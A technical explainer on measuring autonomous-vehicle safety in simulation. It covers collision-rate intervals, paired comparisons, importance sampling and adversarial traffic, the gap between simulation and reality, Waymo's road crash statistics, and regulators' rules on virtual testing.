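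The choice between self-play and the hybrid is less sensitive to uncertainty in the rates. Per 100 trips, the intervals for self-play relative to the hybrid run from 0.1 fewer to 7.1 more completed trips and from 1.9 to 4.5 more collisions. Even at the most favourable end of both intervals, self-play is the better choice only for someone who thinks a collision is less bad than about four unfinished trips.

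When collisions are rare, the precision of the estimated rate depends mainly on how many are observed. A 90% interval of about ±30% of the rate requires about 30 collisions ((1.645/0.3)²). Collecting that many takes 750 drives at self-play's collision rate and 3,750 at the hybrid's.

Reporting a rate for a single type of scene requires enough drives in that type of scene. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots, warns that ten trials leave about ±30 percentage points of uncertainty when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

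### Comparing two policies on the same scenes

Some scenes are hard for every policy, so if two policies face different scenes, one may get more of the hard ones. Running both on the same scenes removes this source of error. The comparison then depends only on the scenes where one policy fails and the other doesn't.

The benchmark's policies all faced the same 1,000 scenes, but the published results give only each policy's total. Suppose IDM's 17 collisions and the hybrid's 8 overlapped like this:

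| | Hybrid collides | Hybrid doesn't collide |
|---|---|---|
| IDM collides | 5 | 12 |
| IDM doesn't collide | 3 | 980 |

The five scenes where both collide and the 980 where neither does give no evidence about which is safer. In the other 15, IDM alone collides 12 times and the hybrid alone 3 times. The difference is (12 − 3)/1,000, which is still 0.9 points, but its interval narrows to 0.1–1.7 points and no longer includes zero.

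McNemar's test asks how surprising such a split would be if the policies were equally safe. Each of the 15 scenes would then be like a coin toss. With b and c for the two counts, the exact version, as *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) gives it for a comparison of robot policies, is

p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, i) · (½)^(b+c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenes from b + c. For 12 and 3, p is 0.035, so equally safe policies would produce a split at least this uneven in 3.5% of tests. The same totals can give very different answers, depending on how far the collisions overlap:

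| Both collide | Only IDM collides | Only the hybrid collides | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |

Anyone publishing a comparison should therefore give the number of scenes where only one policy failed, for completions as well as collisions.

A large cross-test also produces false alarms. Five policies make ten pairs, and testing each pair in eight kinds of traffic takes 80 comparisons. If no policy were safer than another, about four of the 80 would still have p below 0.05. *When One Step Is Enough* uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With ten tests, a smallest p of 0.004 would become 0.04, while one of 0.035 would become 0.35.

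Random traffic makes the pairing less exact. A tester can start both runs from the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices, but once one policy brakes and the other doesn't, the traffic reacts differently in each run. Starting both runs from the same scene still removes much of the noise from the comparison.

### Scenes, traffic and training runs

Test results for a learned policy vary with which scenes the tester picked, what the traffic happened to do in them, and how training happened to turn out. Collecting more data on one of these doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the others.

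Suppose a tester runs 100 scenes ten times each, and the ego collides in 40 of the 1,000 drives. The Wilson interval for the collision rate is 3.0 to 5.4%. But if all 40 collisions come from four scenes that end in a crash every time, the tester has found four bad scenes in 100, and the interval for that is 1.6 to 9.8%.

For S scenes with m runs each, the variance of the measured rate is

V_between/S + V_within/(S·m)

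V_between is the variance in risk from scene to scene, and V_within is the average variance between runs of the same scene. Repeating scenes shrinks only the V_within term, so for a fixed number of drives, one run in each of 1,000 scenes is more informative than ten runs in each of 100. Repeats still help show whether a collision in a particular scene was a fluke.

When each scene is run more than once, the tester can resample whole scenes. A program draws 100 scenes at random from the original 100, allowing duplicates, keeps all ten runs of each, and calculates the collision rate. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) does this for a robot controller, with three paired runs per scene and 20,000 rounds, because McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent, and repeats of the same scene are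 not. If there are no collisions, resampling gives an interval of zero width, and the safe choice is to use the zero-collision formula with the number of scenes as n.

Scenes can also depend on each other, for instance when several clips come from one recording. The driving benchmark *Language2Drive* (2026) therefore resamples whole recordings, and one of its tests has only 19 recordings. In *MOVER* (2026), one version of the planner had 29 predicted collisions and another had 18, among 15,357 checks. Treating every collision as independent gives p = 0.14 for the difference, but the paper notes that the evidence is weaker than this, because one moment can produce several collisions and neighbouring moments share a scene.

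Traffic that always takes its most probable action hides the second source of variation. In the earlier example, where 30% of drivers would close the gap on a merging car, such traffic always lets the ego in. If the ego would hit half of the drivers who close the gap, its true collision rate in this scene is 15%, but the measured rate is zero however often the tester repeats the scene. Closing the gap may be the most probable action in other scenes, so the test can still include it. But an action that is never the most probable one, such as running a red light, never happens. The interval doesn't reveal this error, because it only shows how precisely the test measures the collision rate with this traffic.

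Some of BehaviorBench's traffic seems to have no randomness. In the realism test, the aggressive agents' distance from the recorded paths was 5.39 metres both on average and in the best of the 32 runs, so the runs were presumably identical. SMART's runs did differ, with an average distance of 3.74 metres and a best of 1.72 metres.

Training adds a third source of variation, because the same method with a different random seed produces a different policy. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports tests of 50 episodes per trained policy in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. On the easy setting, the catastrophic failure rate ranged from 8% to 50% between training runs of the same method, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points. Testing on only 50 episodes would by itself produce a standard deviation of at most about 7 points, so much of the spread probably came from training.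 Repeating the whole experiment moved the average rate by 7 to 8 points.

A few training runs give only a rough idea of this spread. For Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy, the overall score among IDM vehicles averaged 45.1 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The 95% interval is 45.1 ± 4.30 × 2.6/√3, or about 39 to 52. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, trained each method 20 times and found that the interval shrank from about ±90% of the mean score with two runs to ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Adding more runs after that narrowed the interval only a little.

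Whether variation between training runs matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A company deciding whether to deploy one trained network needs only that network's collision rate, but a researcher comparing the safety of two training methods needs to test several networks from each. The interval of 3.0 to 5.4% for self-play applies only to the network tested, since the benchmark doesn't report how much collision rates vary between training runs.

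### Making rare collisions common

A good policy in ordinary traffic may crash so rarely that even a fast simulator can't produce 30 collisions. Importance sampling gets around this by making dangerous behaviour more frequent in the test and then giving each collision less weight.

Let x stand for everything the background traffic does in an episode, including where it starts. P(x) is the probability of x in natural traffic, and q(x) its probability in the test. The weight of episode i, its likelihood ratio, is

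Wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

and the estimated collision rate is

(1/n) · Σ Cᵢ · Wᵢ

where Cᵢ is 1 if the ego collided and 0 otherwise. When both kinds of traffic start from the same distribution of scenes, W is the product, over all time steps, of the natural probability of each move divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one natural drive in 10,000, and the ego hits it in a fifth of those cases. The true collision rate is 2 per 100,000 drives. The tester makes the car cut in half the time and runs 1,000 drives:

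| | Share of natural drives | Share of test drives | Weight | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-in | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 100 |
| No sharp cut-in | 99.99% | 50% | 1.9998 | 0 |

The raw collision rate is 10%, or 100 collisions in 1,000 drives. With a weight of 0.0002 per collision, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 per 100,000 drives, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.4. The interval is calculated from the spread of the weighted outcomes because the Wilson formula doesn't apply to weighted collisions. Reaching the same precision in natural traffic would take about 5.6 million drives.

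The method works badly if the tester exaggerates the wrong danger. Suppose the ego also crashes once in 100,000 drives for no visible reason. The 500 drives without a cut-in will almost certainly not include such a crash, so the estimate will be about 2 per 100,000 instead of 3, with a misleadingly narrow interval. If they do include one, its weight of nearly 2 will raise the estimate to about 200 per 100,000.

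### Training the traffic to be adversarial

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when the traffic should be dangerous. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes an adversarial move. The researchers change only one vehicle's behaviour at a time, because if many vehicles made adversarial moves over many steps, the weights would be products of many ratios and vary greatly. All the other vehicles drive naturally, so their ratios are 1 and do not affect the weight.

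Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because nearly all driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from it. "Dense" learning keeps only the moments when a background vehicle's choice could affect the chance of a crash, and joins them together as if they were consecutive. In a simpler trial, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of time steps. The network learned the task with dense learning but made no progress with ordinary learning.

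The reward penalises each crash according to its weight, because crashes with large weights make the estimate unstable. When the network learned from traffic it generated itself, it could increase its reward by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate, which made the measured crash rate too low. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed rule that chose the adversarial move 1% of the time.

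They then tested a simulated automated car on 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway. Estimating its crash rate to a precision of ±30% took an average of 91,000 drives in adversarial traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The car crashed in 0.32% of adversarial drives and about 0.000016% of natural ones. Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent in adversarial traffic, but the speed-up was only about a tenth of that because the weights were uneven. With equal weights, about 9,400 adversarial drives would have been enough.

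The weighted rates agreed with the natural ones within the precision of the test. But the 234 million natural drives contained only about 37 crashes, so the natural crash rate itself was uncertain by about a quarter either way.

The highest speed-ups, around 100,000 times, came from tests of a real car driving among virtual traffic on two test tracks. The estimates reached the ±30% target after 156 and 117 tests. Here the researchers replaced their data-based model of natural traffic with a simpler one, made from randomised versions of IDM and the lane-changing rule MOBIL. The speed-up holds for that simpler traffic, but the crash rate is a less reliable guide to the rate on an actual road.

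Later work from the same group includes the method in a proposed safety assessment by independent testers, which also tests the car in set scenarios such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the program scores each possible move by multiplying its natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. A cut-in with a probability of 0.001 and a 30% chance of a crash scores 0.0003, three times as much as hard braking with a probability of 0.01 and a 1% chance of a crash. The vehicle with the highest total score becomes the adversary.

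The crash estimates come from a model of human driving that stands in for the car under test, so the adversary looks for situations that would be dangerous for a person. An automated car may fail in other situations. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. An adversarial test can miss such crashes, so a tester should also run plenty of ordinary drives. These are also the better source for the completion rate, since completed trips are not rare.

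*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated town. After about 3,500 laps, it estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. A system with this crash rate hardly needs an accelerated test, because natural traffic would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. The method is more useful for policies that approach human safety, which would need hundreds of millions of miles of road testing.

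### The answer depends on the assumed traffic

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the same as that of a test in their simulated natural traffic. If that traffic doesn't match real traffic, running more drives makes the estimate converge on the wrong value.

The natural model also has to give dangerous moves a nonzero probability, because any crash that follows from a move with zero natural probability gets a weight of zero. Feng and colleagues built on the traffic simulator SUMO, but had to replace its standard drivers, which follow fixed rules designed to avoid crashes. Learned traffic that always takes its most probable action has the same problem, because every other action has a natural probability of zero.

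SMART, the token-based imitation model, assigns a probability to every move when the tester samples from it, but its training gives little reason to trust the smallest probabilities. Suppose drivers make a dangerous move with probability 0.0005 and the model gives it 0.0001. This error raises the average training loss by only about 0.0004, yet a crash rate that depends on the move comes out at a fifth of its true value. Yan (2023), in *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that simulated traffic must match real traffic statistically, especially in these rare events.

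Researchers can adjust simulated traffic until it crashes as often as human drivers do. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, each driver has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, and the researchers tuned these errors to match crash records. Their simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data. The close match mostly confirms that the tuning worked. The drivers may still respond unrealistically to an automated car, and Liu and colleagues list realistic human behaviour over long periods as an unsolved problem. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train traffic agents on the limited crash data available, so that the agents can shift from normal to risky driving.

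A tester who is unsure about the natural traffic can recalculate the weights under several assumptions without running new drives. In the cut-in example, if sharp cut-ins happen somewhere between once in 20,000 drives and once in 2,000, the same 1,000 test drives give a collision rate between 1 and 10 per 100,000. That range is far wider than the interval of 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 from sampling alone.

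## What the results show about safety on real roads

Even a very precise collision or completion rate in simulation does not establish how the policy would drive on a real road. The evidence needed to establish that depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

Among IDM vehicles on Interactive1k, the hybrid policy caused a collision in 0.8% of drives and the self-play policy in 4.0%. A developer could take this to mean that the hybrid is safer than self-play in this simulator, that it would also be safer on the road, or that it is safe enough to deploy.

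Showing that one policy is safer than another in simulation requires testing both in the same scenes, over enough drives and in more than one kind of traffic. The claim holds up well for the hybrid, which has the lower at-fault collision rate in all eight kinds of traffic in BehaviorBench.

For the hybrid to be safer on the road too, the simulator's errors must not favour one policy much more than the other. If the simulator makes every policy crash ten times too often, the ranking is still correct, but if it fails to reproduce one policy's weakness, the ranking may be wrong. Suppose Policy A crashes in 1% of simulated drives and Policy B in 2%, but A passes other cars with very little room. On the road, small errors in the positions measured by sensors might raise the rates to 5% and 3%. Driving several policies on a track or road would directly test whether they rank in the same order as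 in simulation. In nuPlan, changing only the simulated traffic reversed the order of PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner, so a ranking from simulation may not hold on real streets.

The hybrid could be the best of the five policies and still be far too dangerous to deploy. To judge whether it is safe enough, a developer needs the actual rate of harm for the complete vehicle, including its sensors, in the places and weather where it will drive. Somebody also has to decide what rate is acceptable.

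### Turning 3.7% per drive into a rate per mile

BehaviorBench's reward-conditioned policy, in its normal style, caused a collision in 3.7% of drives among IDM vehicles on Interactive1k. Distelzweig and colleagues give its average speed as 8.95 m/s, and a full scene lasts 9.1 seconds, so a drive covers roughly 80 metres. A mile is 1,609 metres, which gives

0.037 × 1,609 / 81.4 ≈ 0.73 collisions per mile

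or about 730,000 per million miles. A car with this record would cause a collision every 1.4 miles.

Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, according to the benchmark Waymo uses for the five areas where it reports results. The simulated collision rate is nearly 200,000 times as high. Bad driving may explain some of the gap, since this is a small research policy that nobody has proposed to put on a road. But most of the gap probably comes from comparing simulated collisions with real injury crashes.

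One difference is that Interactive1k contains hard scenes. The plain self-play policy's at-fault rate among IDM vehicles was 4.0% there and 1.4% on the random sample. If the same ratio applied to the reward-conditioned policy, the figure of 730,000 would fall to about 260,000, which is still very large.

The conversion also treats an average mile as 20 of these scenes in a row, with no quiet stretches between them. All 1,000 drives cover only about 50 miles, while human drivers average 265,000 miles between injury crashes. Even a policy with no collisions in the test could have a true rate of up to 59,000 collisions per million miles, the 95% upper limit when none are observed.

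The sources also define a collision differently. BehaviorBench counts any contact that its rules attribute to the ego, including a light scrape, while the human benchmark counts only crashes that injure someone. Waymo has to report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. In 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The human benchmark is broader than BehaviorBench on fault, because it includes crashes regardless of who caused them.

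Finally, some simulated collisions result from errors in the simulation, as GigaFlow's developers found in Waymax. Fault rules remove some of these collisions from BehaviorBench's 3.7%, but nobody has measured how many remain. Without measuring each mismatch, a tester can't know what to divide 730,000 by to get a rate for real roads.

### Simulated traffic that crashes as often as real traffic

A simulation that researchers have compared with crashes at a real location is a better starting point. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) modelled a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the vehicles there, and police reports from 2016 to 2020 gave the types and severity of the crashes.

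The NeuralNDE model learns from recordings to predict the next movements of all the vehicles together. Imitation alone produced far too many crashes, so the model also checks for upcoming conflicts. It lets some of them happen, with a probability that depends on the situation, and uses a second network to steer the vehicles out of the rest.

In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types and the severity also matched closely. But Yan and colleagues had set the probability of letting a conflict happen to make the crash rate and crash types fit the real data, so the matches in rate and type are weak evidence, as with Liu and colleagues' tuned traffic.

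The near misses are a better test, because Yan and colleagues don't list them among the things they tuned. The simulated distribution of times between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it was close to the real one. So was the distribution of distances between vehicles that came within 10 metres of each other.

The real roundabout, one of Michigan's most crash-prone junctions, has a rate of about 195 crashes per million miles driven in it. If each crash has one driver at fault, the converted rate of 730,000 above is more than 3,700 times the roundabout's at-fault rate. Difficult roads alone are therefore very unlikely to explain the benchmark's figure.

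NeuralNDE shows that learned traffic can crash about as often as human drivers do, at least at one roundabout with good crash records. Matching a crash rate is different from matching a realism score, which covers only a few seconds of driving. The simulations included no automated car, so the study doesn't test whether the model can predict how often such a car would crash.

### Pairing simulated drives with real ones

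Another approach is to drive a car on the road, rebuild the same scenes in a simulator and compare the two. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sim2Val*, using an internal simulator that reconstructs recorded streets and can generate new camera views when the car leaves its original path. They had 138 paired drives through intersections and 75 on curvy roads, all with the same driving policy. For each drive, they measured the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the middle of the lane.

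Simulated and real results had a correlation above 0.9 on both measures. This allowed the researchers to use extra simulated drives to improve their estimate of the real average. If F is the result of a real drive, G the result of its simulated twin, and G′ the result of a drive run only in simulation, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) · Σ βG′ⱼ

where n is the number of pairs, k is the number of extra simulated drives, and β sets how much weight the simulator gets.

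Suppose β = 1 and the closest distance averages 9.0 metres in the real drives and 10.0 metres in their simulated twins, so the simulator overstates it by 1 metre. In a much larger set of simulated drives the average is 10.6 metres, which suggests that the paired scenes were slightly tighter than usual. The estimate for the road is 9.0 − 10.0 + 10.6 = 9.6 metres. The simulator's error cancels out if it is consistent, so even an inaccurate simulator can be useful.

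How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction

ρ² · k / (k + n)

Luo and colleagues used 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 extra simulated drives, to reduce the variance of their estimate of closest distance at intersections by 82.9%. Matching that precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 drives. If the correlation between real and simulated results were 0.5, the same number of drives would reduce the variance by only 21%.

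Results from two test settings don't always correlate strongly. Luo and colleagues also compared how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands in simulation and in reality. The correlation was 0.07, and adding 400 simulated trials barely improved the estimate. In nuPlan, they compared scenes with non-reactive and reactive traffic. The correlation for the share of intersection scenes with a time to collision under one second was about 0.43, even though both results came from simulation.

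The strong result for the real car may partly reflect how the pairs were made. The same policy drove in the real and simulated versions of each scene, so the simulated car probably stayed close to the real car's path. This is an easy test for the traffic agents. The results for a new policy that merges earlier or later would depend much more on how the simulated drivers respond.

The method also can't yet be used for collisions as it is for distances. A competent car may have no collisions in 138 drives, which leaves nothing to correlate. Luo and colleagues describe their method as a way to estimate averages and leave rare, dangerous outcomes to other parts of validation.

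Neither NeuralNDE nor Sim2Val tests whether several policies rank in the same order in simulation as on real roads. A developer would need that evidence to say that the hybrid is safer than self-play outside BehaviorBench.

The wider literature has similar gaps. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% report some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies use measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. For example, a study may show that simulated camera images look right without showing that the car brakes at the right moment.

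Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can miss failures that would happen on the road, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that would never happen there, which leads engineers to work on problems the car doesn't have. BehaviorBench could do both in one test. Perfect knowledge of every vehicle's position makes driving easier than it really is, while a replayed cyclist who rides into a stationary car makes it harder. Even if the simulated collision rate matched the rate on real roads, it could be because these errors offset each other.

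### What positions and speeds leave out

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts: the road and weather, the other road users, the car's sensing, its estimate of its own position, its physical response to commands, and the computer that runs the software. BehaviorBench models the road layout and the other road users, and uses a simple formula for the car's response. It supplies exact positions, so it leaves out sensing and position estimation. The simulator also waits for the policy to choose an action, whereas on a road, a delay of 0.2 seconds at 15 m/s means the car travels 3 more metres before it starts to brake.

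The exact positions a policy receives even include those of objects a real car couldn't see. If the ego vehicle is turning across oncoming traffic and a van hides a motorcycle, the policy in BehaviorBench, PufferDrive and nuPlan can still receive the motorcycle's position and speed. Distelzweig and colleagues note that Waymax and V-Max, a simulator built on it, have an option to hide objects that others block from view. Using it would show whether a policy slows down when its view is poor, without having to simulate camera images.

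Pedestrians and cyclists matter more to road safety than their role in these tests suggests. By Waymo's figures, about a fifth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers involve a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. BehaviorBench replays the recorded paths of pedestrians and cyclists, so a test can count how often the ego vehicle hits them but can't show whether a person at the kerb could tell from its driving that it is stopping.

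Severity is easier to add. Researchers often measure it by delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash. If two vehicles don't bounce apart, the change for vehicle 1 is

Δv₁ = closing speed · m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. When a car drives at 10 m/s into a stationary car of the same weight, each changes speed by 5 m/s. If it hits a stationary lorry ten times as heavy, its own speed changes by 9.1 m/s and the lorry's by only 0.9 m/s. Yan and colleagues used delta-V to estimate how badly the people inside would be hurt. A tester who did the same could report expected injuries next to the collision rate, which would at least be in the same units as road statistics.

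People may drive differently around automated cars, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their model may need changes to account for this. If drivers learn that a robotaxi always gives way, some will start to cut in front of it, and a model trained on traffic without automated cars has no examples of this. Others may keep a greater distance. Crashes could become more or less frequent as a result, and the effect may change as automated cars become more common.

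Rahmani and colleagues list "counterfactual validity under intervention" among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation did not fully address. This means that a model must correctly predict what other drivers would have done if the car being tested had acted differently. Recordings can't show this, so the most direct evidence about a new kind of car comes from letting it drive among people, first with a safety driver and then in small numbers.

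### What road miles can establish

Waymo has by far the most useful road record for this purpose, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers on the same types of road in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The last column below gives the distance a car would have to drive without any such crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the human rate, calculated with the rule of three.

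| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 14 million |

Chance can't plausibly explain these differences. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. A 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time, but adding several missing cases would still leave the total far below 58.

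The choice of human benchmark affects the result more than chance does. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for the two more serious outcomes, which if anything understates its advantage.

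Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but its front-to-rear injury crashes, which made up nearly half of its injury crashes, were only 48% below. The figures don't show how often the Waymo car was the one in front. If it usually was, many simulator benchmarks would classify most of these crashes as someone else's fault and leave them out of the headline rate.

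Waymo compiles these comparisons itself, but outside researchers have also found fewer crashes. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four areas, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 put its injury crashes in Austin 84% below the human rate. The studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both can be right. Even so, the Institute's Austin result suggests that a good average can hide a place where the cars do worse.

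Waymo's safety record applies to the roads where its cars drove. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider it a limitation that Waymo uses only pre-mapped urban roads, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. Within those limits, the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers would. It doesn't show whether a policy that has driven only in BehaviorBench would be safe on real roads.

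Such evidence requires a great deal of driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the best-known version of this argument, estimates how many miles it would take to demonstrate that an automated car is reliable. Suppose human driving causes one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average. A car would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. If it does cause some deaths but is 20% safer than people, it would need to drive more than 5 billion miles to have about a half chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

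Waymo's total mileage grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, driving 300 million miles would take a year and a half. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that software changes can require new evidence. By the time a fleet has driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, much of its software may have changed.

This is the main reason to want trustworthy simulation. Accelerated tests like the one in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* need far fewer drives, but they still depend on the traffic model. Data from road miles comes too late to justify the first deployment. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness through a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe for a particular use.

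### When a stopped car is the danger

A car that fails to finish its trip can endanger people without hitting anyone. Zhou and colleagues cite reports of drivers illegally overtaking hesitant Waymo cars around 2018. If one of those drivers had hit an oncoming car, the Waymo car would have had no collision, even though its hesitation was part of the cause.

Waymo's published comparison of crash rates would also leave out a crash between other vehicles trying to avoid a stopped robotaxi. It counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, to match the police data on human-driven cars, which makes the comparison fairer. It has no equivalent of a completion rate.

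How dangerous a stop is depends on where it happens. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 34 metres to stop from 13 m/s, a normal city speed, and 120 metres to stop from 30 m/s on a freeway. A car that reaches the end of a double merge without completing it may stop where drivers on both sides are looking for gaps in the next lane and not at the road ahead.

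The stationary car and the queue behind it disappear when the simulation times out, but on a real road the car would stay there until it could drive on or somebody moved it. Two policies with the same 10% timeout rate could therefore differ greatly in the danger they create. A tester can make timeouts more informative by recording whether the ego vehicle stopped at the roadside, in a traffic lane or across a junction, and by running the simulation for another minute to see what happens to the vehicles behind.

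Completing more trips isn't always safer. If the ego vehicle's sensors fail or the road ahead is flooded, it should stop in a safe place, and a benchmark that counts this as a failure rewards policies for driving on. The completion rate can be used as a safety measure only if justified stops are counted separately. BehaviorBench has no sensor faults or floods, so nearly all its timeouts come from the policy, the traffic or the time limit.

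### What regulators accept from simulation

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The regulation allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence, but only as part of a larger argument.

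The argument takes the form of a safety case. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard differs from the human average in Waymo's comparison, because police crash records include drunk and distracted drivers. According to UN News, auditors must also check how the manufacturer manages safety throughout the system's life.

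No simulated collision rate appears to be enough to pass. The law firm Sidley describes a draft of the companion Global Technical Regulation as relying on "safety assurance" instead of explicit performance figures, so a developer who reports 0.8% at-fault collisions has no legal threshold to compare that rate with.

The rules do require credible virtual test tools. A manufacturer citing a collision rate in learned traffic would presumably have to explain where the traffic agents came from, how closely they match human drivers, and how well simulated results have predicted results on a track or road. The comparisons by Yan and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues are examples of such evidence, although neither would support a claim about a different car in a different city.

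Regulators are still working out how far to extend this approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises a workshop in May on allowing simulation under other UN vehicle rules. Most participants wanted to build on the text written for automated driving, but they still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need. Some of these questions also make a benchmark's collision rate hard to interpret.

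Since 2022, the European Union has had a type-approval law for automated driving that includes criteria for judging results from virtual tools. The EU has also limited registrations of driverless vehicles to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. If each of those vehicles drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 75 million miles. That is enough to detect a high rate of serious injuries early, but only a quarter of the distance needed to learn much about deaths.

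In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to approve unlimited numbers of cars for one automated use, valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The approval tests include versions of both completion rate and collision rate. To pass the completion test, the car must drive itself from the drop-off point to the parking space. In the collision test, it must stop before reaching an object the size of the smallest road user it is designed to detect, then drive on once the object is gone.
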